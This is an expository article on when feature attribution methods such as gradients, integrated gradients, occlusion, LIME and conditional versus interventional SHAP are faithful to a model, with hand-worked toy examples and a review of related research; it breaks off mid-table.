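# When a feature attribution is faithful to a model

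## Attribution functions, and what faithfulness asks of them

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It scores each input, or feature, such as a loan applicant's income or one pixel of an image, by how much it contributed to the output. Developers use attributions to find out why a model makes a mistake, and auditors use them to check whether a model relies on traits like race or gender.

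An attribution is faithful when its scores match what the model computes. In some settings the law requires this. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing these reasons by attribution score. If the scores do not match the model, the applicant may fix something that had no effect on the decision.

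There are many attribution methods, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% reported encountering conflicting explanations in their day-to-day work.

### How the methods assign scores

The model is a function f that takes n features, x = (x1, ..., xn), and returns one number, which for a classifier is usually the score of one class. An attribution function takes f, an input x and usually something to compare x with, and returns one score φ per feature. The comparison can be a baseline, which is a single reference input such as a black image, or a background distribution, which is a population of inputs that supplies replacement values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the need for a baseline to the way people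 assign blame, which involves imagining what would have happened without the cause.

The gradient needs no baseline at all. The score of a feature is the slope of the output along that feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it on image classifiers and argued from the linear case. In a linear model the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives. (They kept only the absolute values, to draw heatmaps; the signs matter here.)

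A slope describes tiny changes and can miss large ones. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their own method, integrated gradients, collects the slopes all the way along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

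$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With x′ = 0, this gives the feature a score of 1, the whole of the rise.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output drops. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use zero as the replacement value:

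$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Let v(S) stand for the expected output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature i adds when it joins the features in S. The weight in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all n features are added in random order. The score is therefore the average of what feature i adds over all possible orders. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) treats the Shapley value as a kind of occlusion that tests many sets of features instead of one feature at a time.

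Most models cannot run with features missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling the gaps, and there are two main ones. Conditional SHAP draws the absent features from inputs that share the values of the present ones. Interventional SHAP draws them without regard to the present ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

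where S̄ is the set of absent features. The name SHAP is due to Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined it with the conditional rule and offered the interventional one as an approximation that holds if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right definition all along.

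Their example has f(x1, x2) = x1 and two binary features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The average output is 1/2. At x = (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/4, although f does not depend on x2, because knowing that x2 is 1 implies that x1 is 1. Interventional SHAP gives 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2. The word "interventional" can mislead, since the intervention is on the model's inputs and not on anything in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves the word "causal" for variants that also account for how the features affect one another in the world.

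*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of x by switching parts of it off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies close to x. LIME then fits a linear model with few terms to the results and reports the coefficients as scores.

### One model, worked by hand

A very small model is enough to make these methods disagree:

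f(x) = 2·x1 + x2·x3

There are four independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The fourth, x4, is in the data but not in the formula. The average output is zero. For the input x = (1, 1, −1, 1), f = 2 − 1 = 1.

For the gradient, the partial derivatives are 2, x3, x2 and 0, so the scores are (2, −1, 1, 0).

For integrated gradients from the zero baseline, the path consists of the points (α, α, −α, α). The slope along x2 is −α, which averages −0.5 over the path, and multiplying by x2 = 1 gives −0.5. The slope along x3 is α, which averages 0.5, and multiplying by x3 = −1 gives −0.5. The scores are (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0).

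Because the features are independent, the conditional and interventional rules give the same Shapley values. Adding x1 contributes 2 in every order. The product x2·x3 averages to zero until both factors are present, when it becomes −1. The whole −1 is therefore assigned to whichever of x2 and x3 is added later. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each receives −0.5. The SHAP attribution is (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0), the same as for integrated gradients.

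For occlusion, setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 1 to −1, so x1 scores 2. Setting x2 to zero makes the product zero and raises the output from 1 to 2, so x2 scores −1. Setting x3 to zero has the same effect, so x3 also scores −1.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
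| SHAP, conditional or interventional | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion to zero | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column bears on a property called completeness. Scores are complete when they add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the reference:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

With a background distribution, the average output E[f(X)] replaces f(x′). Lundberg and Lee call the same property local accuracy. Both f(x′) and E[f(X)] are zero in this model, so the attributions should sum to 1. Integrated gradients and SHAP give attributions that do. Occlusion gives a different sum because it counts the product's −1 twice, once for each factor. The gradient's sum is also not 1, but there is no reason to expect a sum of slopes to equal the output.

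Completeness is useful because, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to a score's size and sign. Each score becomes a share of a definite quantity, in the units of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues think this matters most where people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. But completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. A rule that assigns the whole output to x4 returns (0, 0, 0, 1) here, which is complete but gives no true information about any single feature.

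### Which scores are right

The table gives scores of +1, −0.5 and −1 for x3, and each correctly measures something different. The gradient is +1 because the output rises at a rate of 1 as x3 moves up slightly from −1. The occlusion score is −1 because setting x3 to zero raises the output by 1, which means that its present value lowers the output by 1. Sharing that reduction equally with x2 gives −0.5. The difference in sign is not a contradiction, since x3's present value lowers the output and raising x3 lessens that effect.

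In an investment example from Ancona and colleagues, ranking the inputs by slope gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution. An investor puts x1 = $100,000 into one investment and x2 = $1,000 into another, and the final capital is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the contributions to the final capital are $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment contributes far more. Slopes are therefore the right measure for deciding what to change, but not for explaining where the present output came from.

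That does not settle the disagreement between occlusion and SHAP, since both measure contributions to the present output. In the small model, removing x2 changes the output by −1 (counted as a drop), removing x3 changes it by −1, and removing both together also changes it by −1. No two numbers a and b satisfy a = −1, b = −1 and a + b = −1, so a method that gives each feature one number must get at least one of these removals wrong. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that five methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion, match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same scores.

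Integrated gradients scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline moves from all zeros to (1, 1, 1, 1), where the output is 3, x differs from it only in x3. The scores become (0, 0, −2, 0), although the model and the prediction have not changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar example and conclude that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

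Even methods that all use the Shapley value can give different attributions for the same output. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) take a toy hiring model that recommends only men who are good lifters, and explain its output for one such man. They compute four published Shapley-based methods exactly, so there is no sampling error, but the score for being male still ranges from 0.028 to 0.375. The methods differ only in how they fill in absent features.

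We can't say which scores are right until we say what they are supposed to be right about. Shanklin and colleagues treat faithfulness as a kind of accuracy, which needs a definite claim, and a vector of scores does not come with one. One reader may take the scores as a prediction of how the output changes when features change, another as a ranking, and another as a way to pick out the few features that matter. An evaluator has to choose a reading, and then choose which changed inputs to compare with x and how to combine the results.

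*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness formally. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and if the model's training covered the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

We can apply the first condition to the small model with a tolerance of 0.1. If the family is "set one feature to zero", the occlusion scores are exact and the SHAP scores miss by 0.5 on both x2 and x3. If the family is "set all features to zero at once", the SHAP scores are exact and the occlusion scores miss by 1. The verdict reverses even though the model, input and scores are the same. The training condition matters here too, because the features are always +1 or −1 in the data, so an input with a zero in it never occurs. The formula for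 f still works at zero, but a trained network may behave strangely there.

Faithfulness is still not a matter of taste, because a definition can be too weak to be worth satisfying. The vector (0, 0, 0, 1) also passes when the only intervention is to set every feature to zero, but it fails when we change x1 or x4 alone.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people and is often what they judge it by. The standard source for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg took the terms from earlier work and argued that researchers kept conflating the two. They also argued that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's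 quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Improved user performance is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the correct answers more and do better at their task, even though the highlighting does not reflect how the model reached any answer.

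Suppose the small model makes credit decisions, with x1 as the applicant's postcode and x4 as their income. The scores (0, −0.5, −0.5, 2) wrongly attribute the postcode's influence to income. They add up to 1, as they should, and a loan officer would probably find them more sensible than the true ones. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, cite experiments on predicting reoffending, college acceptance and credit, in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender and leave users thinking the model is harmless. The same concern now applies to the explanations that large language models write for their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

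The vocabulary is not settled. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found papers using the same word for different properties and different words for the same property. "Fidelity", for instance, often means faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so nearly all such explanations would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. For example, no four scores can record every effect of removing the factors of the product x2·x3.

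### No credit for what is ignored, no silence about what is used

A faithful attribution must meet two requirements, whichever comparisons an evaluator picks. The first is the null condition, which says that if the model's output does not depend on a feature, that feature scores zero at every input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this Sensitivity(b), and other authors call it the dummy axiom. Conditional SHAP violates it in the example of Janzing and colleagues, where x2 scores 1/4 even though the output does not depend on it.

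A faithful explanation also gives a nonzero score to any feature whose change alters the output within the comparisons that the explanation is about. The limit to those comparisons is needed because x1 rightly scored zero against the baseline (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same value of x1 as the input. Sundararajan and colleagues state a narrow version of this requirement, called Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient violates Sensitivity(a) on the flat part of the ReLU example.

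Neither requirement implies the other. A rule that gives every feature a score of zero never credits x4, but it also leaves out x1, x2 and x3, which the model uses. A rule that splits the output equally gives each feature 0.25 at x = (1, 1, −1, 1). These scores are complete and include every feature the model uses, but they give x4 as much credit as x1.

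## What it means for a model to depend on an input

The null condition turns on whether the output "depends" on a feature, and that word can mean at least five different things:

- *Global dependence*: somewhere in the model's domain, two inputs differ only in this feature and have different outputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call a feature without it a dummy. The null condition uses this meaning.
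- *Dependence on the data*: two such inputs exist within the data support, the region where the data lie.
- *Local dependence*: at a given input, a small change to this feature alone changes the output. For a feature with only two values, the small change is a flip.
- *Relevance*: the feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set for a given prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if dropping any member breaks that guarantee.
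- *Association*: the feature and the output are statistically related, so learning the feature's value changes the odds of the outputs.

Dependence on the data, local dependence and relevance each imply global dependence. Association and global dependence do not imply each other. In the model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, the output is 3, 1, −1 or −3 with equal probability whether x2 is +1 or −1. So x2 has no association with the output, although flipping x2 always changes the output by 2.

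### Three hard cases

The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has no local dependence on x at x = 2, because its output is flat above x = 1. With data spread from 0 to 3, it does depend on x in every other sense. Changing x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, and the output isn't guaranteed to be 1 unless we fix x at 2.

The OR function returns 1 if either of its two inputs is 1. When both are 1, flipping either one alone leaves the output at 1, so anyone who tests the inputs one at a time will conclude that neither matters. But either input being 1 is enough to guarantee the output, so both are relevant. The Shapley value is positive for both. If each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is 3/4. Fixing one input at 1 raises the average to 1, and then fixing the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input receives half of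 the 1/4 increase, or 1/8.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of inputs as sufficient if fixing it keeps the average output close to the current one, and as necessary if removing it returns the average output to the baseline. In the OR function, x1 is sufficient but not necessary, because x2 keeps the output at 1 when x1 is removed, so only the pair is necessary.

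The last case is the copied feature from Janzing and colleagues' example, where f = x1 and x2 always equals x1. Both are +1 or both are −1, with equal probability. The model ignores x2, yet x2 predicts the output perfectly. Dependence on the data gives the strange answer that f does not depend even on x1, because no two points in the data differ in x1 alone.

| | Saturated, x = 2 | OR at (1, 1), either input | Copy: x1 | Copy: x2 |
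|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global dependence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dependence on the data | yes | yes | no | no |
| Local dependence | no | no | yes | no |
| Relevance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Association | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the relevance row, the features can take any combination of values. If only combinations that appear in the data are allowed, x1 and x2 are each sufficient for the prediction, and both become relevant.

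### True to the model or true to the data

The two main rules for Shapley values disagree about the copied feature. With no features present, the expected output is 0 under both rules. With x1 present, or with both present, it is x1. They differ when only x2 is present:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(\{2\}) = \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = x_1 \qquad v_{\text{int}}(\{2\}) = \mathbb{E}[X_1] = 0$$

Under the conditional rule, whichever feature is added first contributes x1 and the other contributes nothing, so each scores x1/2. Under the interventional rule, feature x1 contributes its full value in both orders, so it scores x1 and the other feature scores 0.

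Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe this as a choice between explaining a particular model and explaining the correlations in the data. They think the choice should depend on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional rule standard.

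#### The case for the model

Janzing and colleagues observe that a program's inputs cause its output. They separate a person's true features from the values that someone feeds into the program. For example, we can change the number in an applicant's income field without changing the applicant or the other fields. Setting some fields by hand and letting the rest vary as they do in the population gives the interventional rule, which requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

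Conditional SHAP can break the null condition even though the Shapley value satisfies a dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the function v, not the model f. In the copied-feature case, v changes when x2 joins, so x2 is not a dummy in v, although it is one in f.

Conditional SHAP can give large scores to features that a model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi take a model that outputs y² and ignores x. Almost all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but there is a very rare point at x = 5, y = 5. The output there is 25, about 22.5 above average, and conditional SHAP attributes half of that difference to x. They also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven. In a fairness audit, a score like that could convince people that the model uses a trait it does not use.

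Conditional SHAP is also hard to apply in practice because we rarely know the conditional distribution it draws from. Sundararajan and Najmi show that estimating this distribution directly from the training data can make the scores uninformative. When every value of every feature is unique, any one feature identifies the patient, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Averaging over every order then gives all ten features equal scores. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Smoothing helps, but then the scores depend on how much we smooth.

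Chen and colleagues tested the two rules on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by score. They then set up to ten features to their average values, in the order of the ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average:

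$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

That product is exactly how much the output changes when we set the feature to its average, so the interventional ranking was almost certain to score best. Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models and treated the same product as the true contribution.

#### The case for the data

To score the copied feature, interventional SHAP has to run the model on inputs like (1, −1), which never occur. The models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 return the same output on every input that the data can contain, but interventional SHAP gives them three different attributions: (x1, 0), (0, x1) and (x1/2, x1/2). Conditional SHAP gives all three models (x1/2, x1/2). The differences are irrelevant to someone who cares only about how the model behaves in use.

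Sometimes people use a model only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, a kind of regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. They got a similar improvement by keeping interventional SHAP and replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas computing conditional SHAP took six hours.

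An auditor may want an attribution method to credit features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without using body mass index (BMI). Conditional SHAP still credited BMI because it correlates with the features in the model. If the omitted feature were a protected trait like race, an auditor could use such a score to detect that the model has found a proxy, though Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies. Sundararajan and Najmi call the same kind of score misleading. Both views make sense, since one concerns whether the output carries information about the trait and the other concerns whether the formula contains it.

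A preprint from July 2026 takes the side of the data for models that forecast time series. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) sets two conditions for an admissible attribution:

1. On-manifold evaluation: two models that agree everywhere on the data support get identical attributions.
2. Conditional separation: a feature scores zero if, given all the other features, it is statistically independent of the output.

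The preprint tests these conditions with two readings, an earlier one x1 and a later one x2, where x2 follows from x1:

| Model | Relation in the data | Required score for x1 | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| β·x2 | x2 = δ·x1 + noise | zero | 0.00 |
| β·x2 + γ·x1 | x2 = δ·x1 + noise | nonzero | 0.42 |
| β·x2 + γ·(x2 − δ·x1) | x2 = δ·x1 exactly | zero | 0.20 |

KernelSHAP, a common implementation of interventional SHAP, fails only on the last model, where the term in brackets is always zero in the data. The four gradient methods in the test, including integrated gradients, fail there too. Whether 0.20 is an error depends on the meaning of "depend", because the formula contains x1 and the output would change if someone entered a value of x1 that broke the pattern. In the first model, conditional SHAP wrongly credits x1, but interventional SHAP gives it a score of zero. The preprint includes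 a proof sketch that both kinds wrongly credit x1, but its own measurement confirms the zero interventional score.

FIT and WinIT, which draw replacement values from a learned conditional distribution, scored x1 at zero in all three models and so missed the second model's real dependence on it. Dynamask, which replaces values with a smoothed version of the series, scored x1 at 0.01 in the second model. The preprint counts this as a success, but it counts the same score from another method on the first model as a failure.

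The copied feature is a serious problem for these conditions. Once we know either x1 or x2, the other tells us nothing more about the output. Conditional separation therefore requires both scores to be zero, even though the output varies. No complete attribution can meet this requirement, because its scores must add up to x1.

Two papers offer compromises. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) guarantees a score of zero only when neither the model nor the density of the data changes with the feature. *Causal Shapley Values* uses the causal relationships between features. If x2 is a copy of x1, changing x2 does not change x1, and x2 scores zero. If x1 is the copy, changing x2 also changes x1, and each scores x1/2. When a common cause produces the correlation, the causal scores match the interventional ones.

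The model side has the better argument when the aim is faithfulness, because interventional SHAP meets the null condition, while conditional SHAP mixes global dependence with association in a single number. The objection about impossible inputs still has force, but its strength depends on who supplies the inputs. An applicant who edits one field of a form can produce a combination absent from the training data, and the model's output for it then matters a great deal.

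### Which features fix a prediction

Both sides of that dispute measure how much a feature changes the average output. Another approach is to identify which features determine the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Interpretations* (Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue, 2021) builds on the definition of a function. An input functionally depends on a set of features if every data point that shares its values on those features also has its label. The explanation of the input is the smallest such set.

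If the model's label for one input depends on x1 alone, then x1 must also be enough to settle the label of every other input with the same value of x1. We can test whether an attribution method respects this property without knowing the right answer in advance, and Afchar and colleagues found that some widely used methods violate it. The smallest set of features that settles a label need not be unique, however. When x2 is a copy of x1, {x1} and {x2} are equally good.

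Real outputs are noisy or continuous, so Afchar and colleagues relax the definition. One version measures how much the output still varies after we fix the inputs in the set. In the small model at x = (1, 1, −1, 1), the variance of the output is 5 with no inputs fixed. Fixing x1 reduces it to 1. Fixing x2 as well leaves it at 1, and fixing x3 too reduces it to 0. With a tolerance of 1, the explanation is {x1}, which omits the product x2·x3.

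Logic-based explanation keeps the strict version and considers every combination of feature values, whether or not it occurs in the data. Its minimal sufficient sets are called abductive explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example in which relevance changes with the input. The classifier returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x1 is 0 and x3 is 1. At (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so all three features are relevant. At (1, 0, 1), the output is 0 and the only minimal sufficient set is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant to this prediction even though the classifier uses it for other inputs.

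A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the other features stay fixed. The prediction at (1, 0, 1) has two contrastive explanations, {x1} and {x2}. A feature appears in some contrastive explanation exactly when it appears in some abductive one, so both kinds of explanation identify the same relevant features.

### A relevant feature with a score of zero

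*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that Shapley values do not always reflect a feature's relevance. One classifier in the paper has four features, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 on six of the 16 inputs: 0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. On the input 0011 it returns 0.

Fixing x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 guarantees that output, and so does fixing x2 = 0 and x4 = 1. There are no other minimal sufficient sets. So x1, x2 and x4 are relevant and x3 is irrelevant. With all inputs equally likely, the Shapley values are

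$$\phi = \left(-\tfrac{1}{8},\ -\tfrac{1}{3},\ \tfrac{1}{12},\ 0\right)$$

The irrelevant x3 gets a nonzero score and the relevant x4 gets zero. To see why, consider what x4 adds to each set it can join:

| x4 joins | Average output before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| x1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | +1/8 |
| x2 | 1/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| x3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
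| x1, x3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| x2, x3 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning x4 makes an output of 1 more likely when some sets of features are already known and less likely when others are. Sets of the same size carry the same weight, so these changes cancel in the average. The features are independent here, so the conditional and interventional rules give the same result.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one on at least one of the 16 inputs. In 4%, at least one input shows the pattern in the table, where a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not. Counting each input separately, the first problem occurs in about 10% of cases and the second in about 0.5%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for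 Explainability* proves that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three.

Marques-Silva and Huang's examples show that a Shapley value does not measure relevance, which matters if people read it that way. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. None of the examples breaks the null condition, because x3 is irrelevant only to one prediction. The classifier does use x3, since changing the input from 1000 to 1010 changes the output from 0 to 1.

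In another of their examples, the classifier returns 1 only when x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. On the input 0000 it returns 0. The zeros in x2, x3 and x4 guarantee this whatever x1 is, so x1 is irrelevant. But x1 gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, against −0.12 for each of the others. A defender of Shapley values can answer that x1's value is positive because x1 = 0 made an output of 1 more likely, and that the other features outweighed it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because x1 plays no role in changing the prediction either. They are right about minimal changes, since flipping any one of the other three features is enough. But if x1 were 1, no change to those three could produce an output of 1, and this dependence on x1 affects its Shapley value but not its relevance.

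### Changing the value function

Two years later the same two researchers, with a new co-author, moved the blame. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, argue that the Shapley value itself is sound and that the fault lies in what people feed into it. The usual v(S) is an expected output. They replace it with a test of sufficiency:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

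A feature now receives credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

For the four-feature classifier at 0011, a set is sufficient when it contains x2 and at least one of x1 and x4. Working through the orders gives corrected scores of 1/6 for x1, 2/3 for x2, 0 for x3 and 1/6 for x4. The irrelevant x3 now scores zero, and x2, which is in both minimal sufficient sets, scores highest.

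One example is a regression tree with two features, x1 and x2. Its output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. At (1, 1), ordinary SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1/4, even though x1 = 1 alone determines the output. The corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

When the output is numerical, we have to decide how large a difference counts as a change in the prediction. The paper sets the tolerance at 0.5, which is the gap between 3/2 and 1. If a gap of 0.5 counts as a change, the corrected scores are 1 and 0. If it does not, x2 = 1 is also sufficient and each feature scores 1/2. A hard threshold can therefore change a feature's score from 0 to 1/2.

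The corrected scores also omit the size and direction of each input's effect. In the small model at x = (1, 1, −1, 1), we need x1, x2 and x3 together to guarantee an output of exactly 1, so each gets 1/3 and x4 gets 0. SHAP gives (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0), which shows that x1 raised the output and contributed more than the product did. The corrected scores sum to 1 for every prediction, rather than to the difference between the output and its average.

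Létoffé and colleagues prove that corrected Shapley values are NP-hard to compute for some classes of Boolean circuit that have fast algorithms for ordinary Shapley values. As a faster substitute, they run the standard SHAP tool on a different function, which returns 1 when an input gets the same prediction as the input being explained and 0 otherwise. On 112 inputs across six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the substitute did so for none. The substitute lacks the corrected values' guarantee, though, because it still averages outputs, and exact Shapley values of yes-or-no functions can misrank features in the same way.

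## Why zero expected attribution is necessary but not sufficient

Under the null condition, a feature that the model ignores must score zero at every input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call this requirement "sensitivity". A score that is zero at every input averages to zero over any collection of inputs, so a zero expected attribution is necessary. If a feature that the model ignores has a nonzero average score, the method violates the null condition for at least one input.

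A feature can have an average attribution of zero even if the model uses it, and a method can be unfaithful even if ignored features average zero under it. For SHAP, the signed average is zero for every feature of every model when the background is the data distribution, so it can't be used to identify ignored features.

### Which methods meet the null condition

Gevaert and Saeys (2024) call the condition "functional null" in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. Their version also covers methods that score interactions, where any group that contains an ignored feature must score zero.

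Interventional SHAP meets the condition, and the proof is short. Let i be a feature that the model ignores, and let S be any set of other features. To compute v_int(S), we take the features in S from x and all the others, including i, from a background draw X. To compute v_int(S ∪ {i}), we do the same but take feature i from x as well. For any one draw, the two inputs differ only in feature i, so the model returns the same output for both:

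$$f(x_S,\, x_i,\, X_R) = f(x_S,\, X_i,\, X_R)$$

where R is the set of features outside S and i. Averaging over the draws gives v_int(S ∪ {i}) = v_int(S). Every bracket in the Shapley formula is then zero, and so is φ_i(x).

This proof doesn't depend on the background distribution, and Merrick and Taly prove the result for every such distribution. The Shapley weights don't matter either, since any weighted sum of zeros is zero. So the result also holds for occlusion, which measures only what a feature adds when all the others are present. The raw gradient and integrated gradients also meet the condition, because the slope along an ignored feature is zero everywhere.

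The proof requires that the model ignore the feature on the mixed inputs as well as on real data. For example, if x2 is a copy of x1, the models x1 and 2·x1 − x2 agree on all real data, but only the first ignores x2.

The proof fails for conditional SHAP, because adding an ignored feature to S can change v_cond(S) if that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the null condition and completeness together determine every score for a model that uses one feature. If f(x) = g(x_j), every other feature must score zero, so completeness gives feature j the whole difference g(x_j) − g(x′_j). Linearity, which requires the scores for a sum of two models to be the sums of their scores, extends this result to single-feature terms in a larger model. In f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 with a zero baseline, the first term must contribute 2·x1 to the score of x1 and nothing to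 the other scores.

For the second term, the three conditions require only that the scores of x2 and x3 add up to x2·x3. At x = (1, 1, −1, 1), the vectors (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0), (2, −1, 0, 0) and (2, 99, −100, 0) all qualify. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the null condition too restrictive. Their objection is fair for additive models, but the conditions restrict the scores very little when features interact.

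### Averages with and without signs

"Expected attribution" can mean either the signed mean, E[φ_i(X)], or the mean absolute attribution, E|φ_i(X)|, where X is an input drawn from the data. If the method meets the null condition, both are zero for a feature the model ignores. But the signed mean can also be zero because positive and negative attributions cancel. The mean absolute attribution is zero only if the attribution is zero at practically every input in the data.

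The small model shows how much this matters. Its SHAP scores at a general input are as follows:

| Feature | SHAP score | Possible values | Signed mean | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
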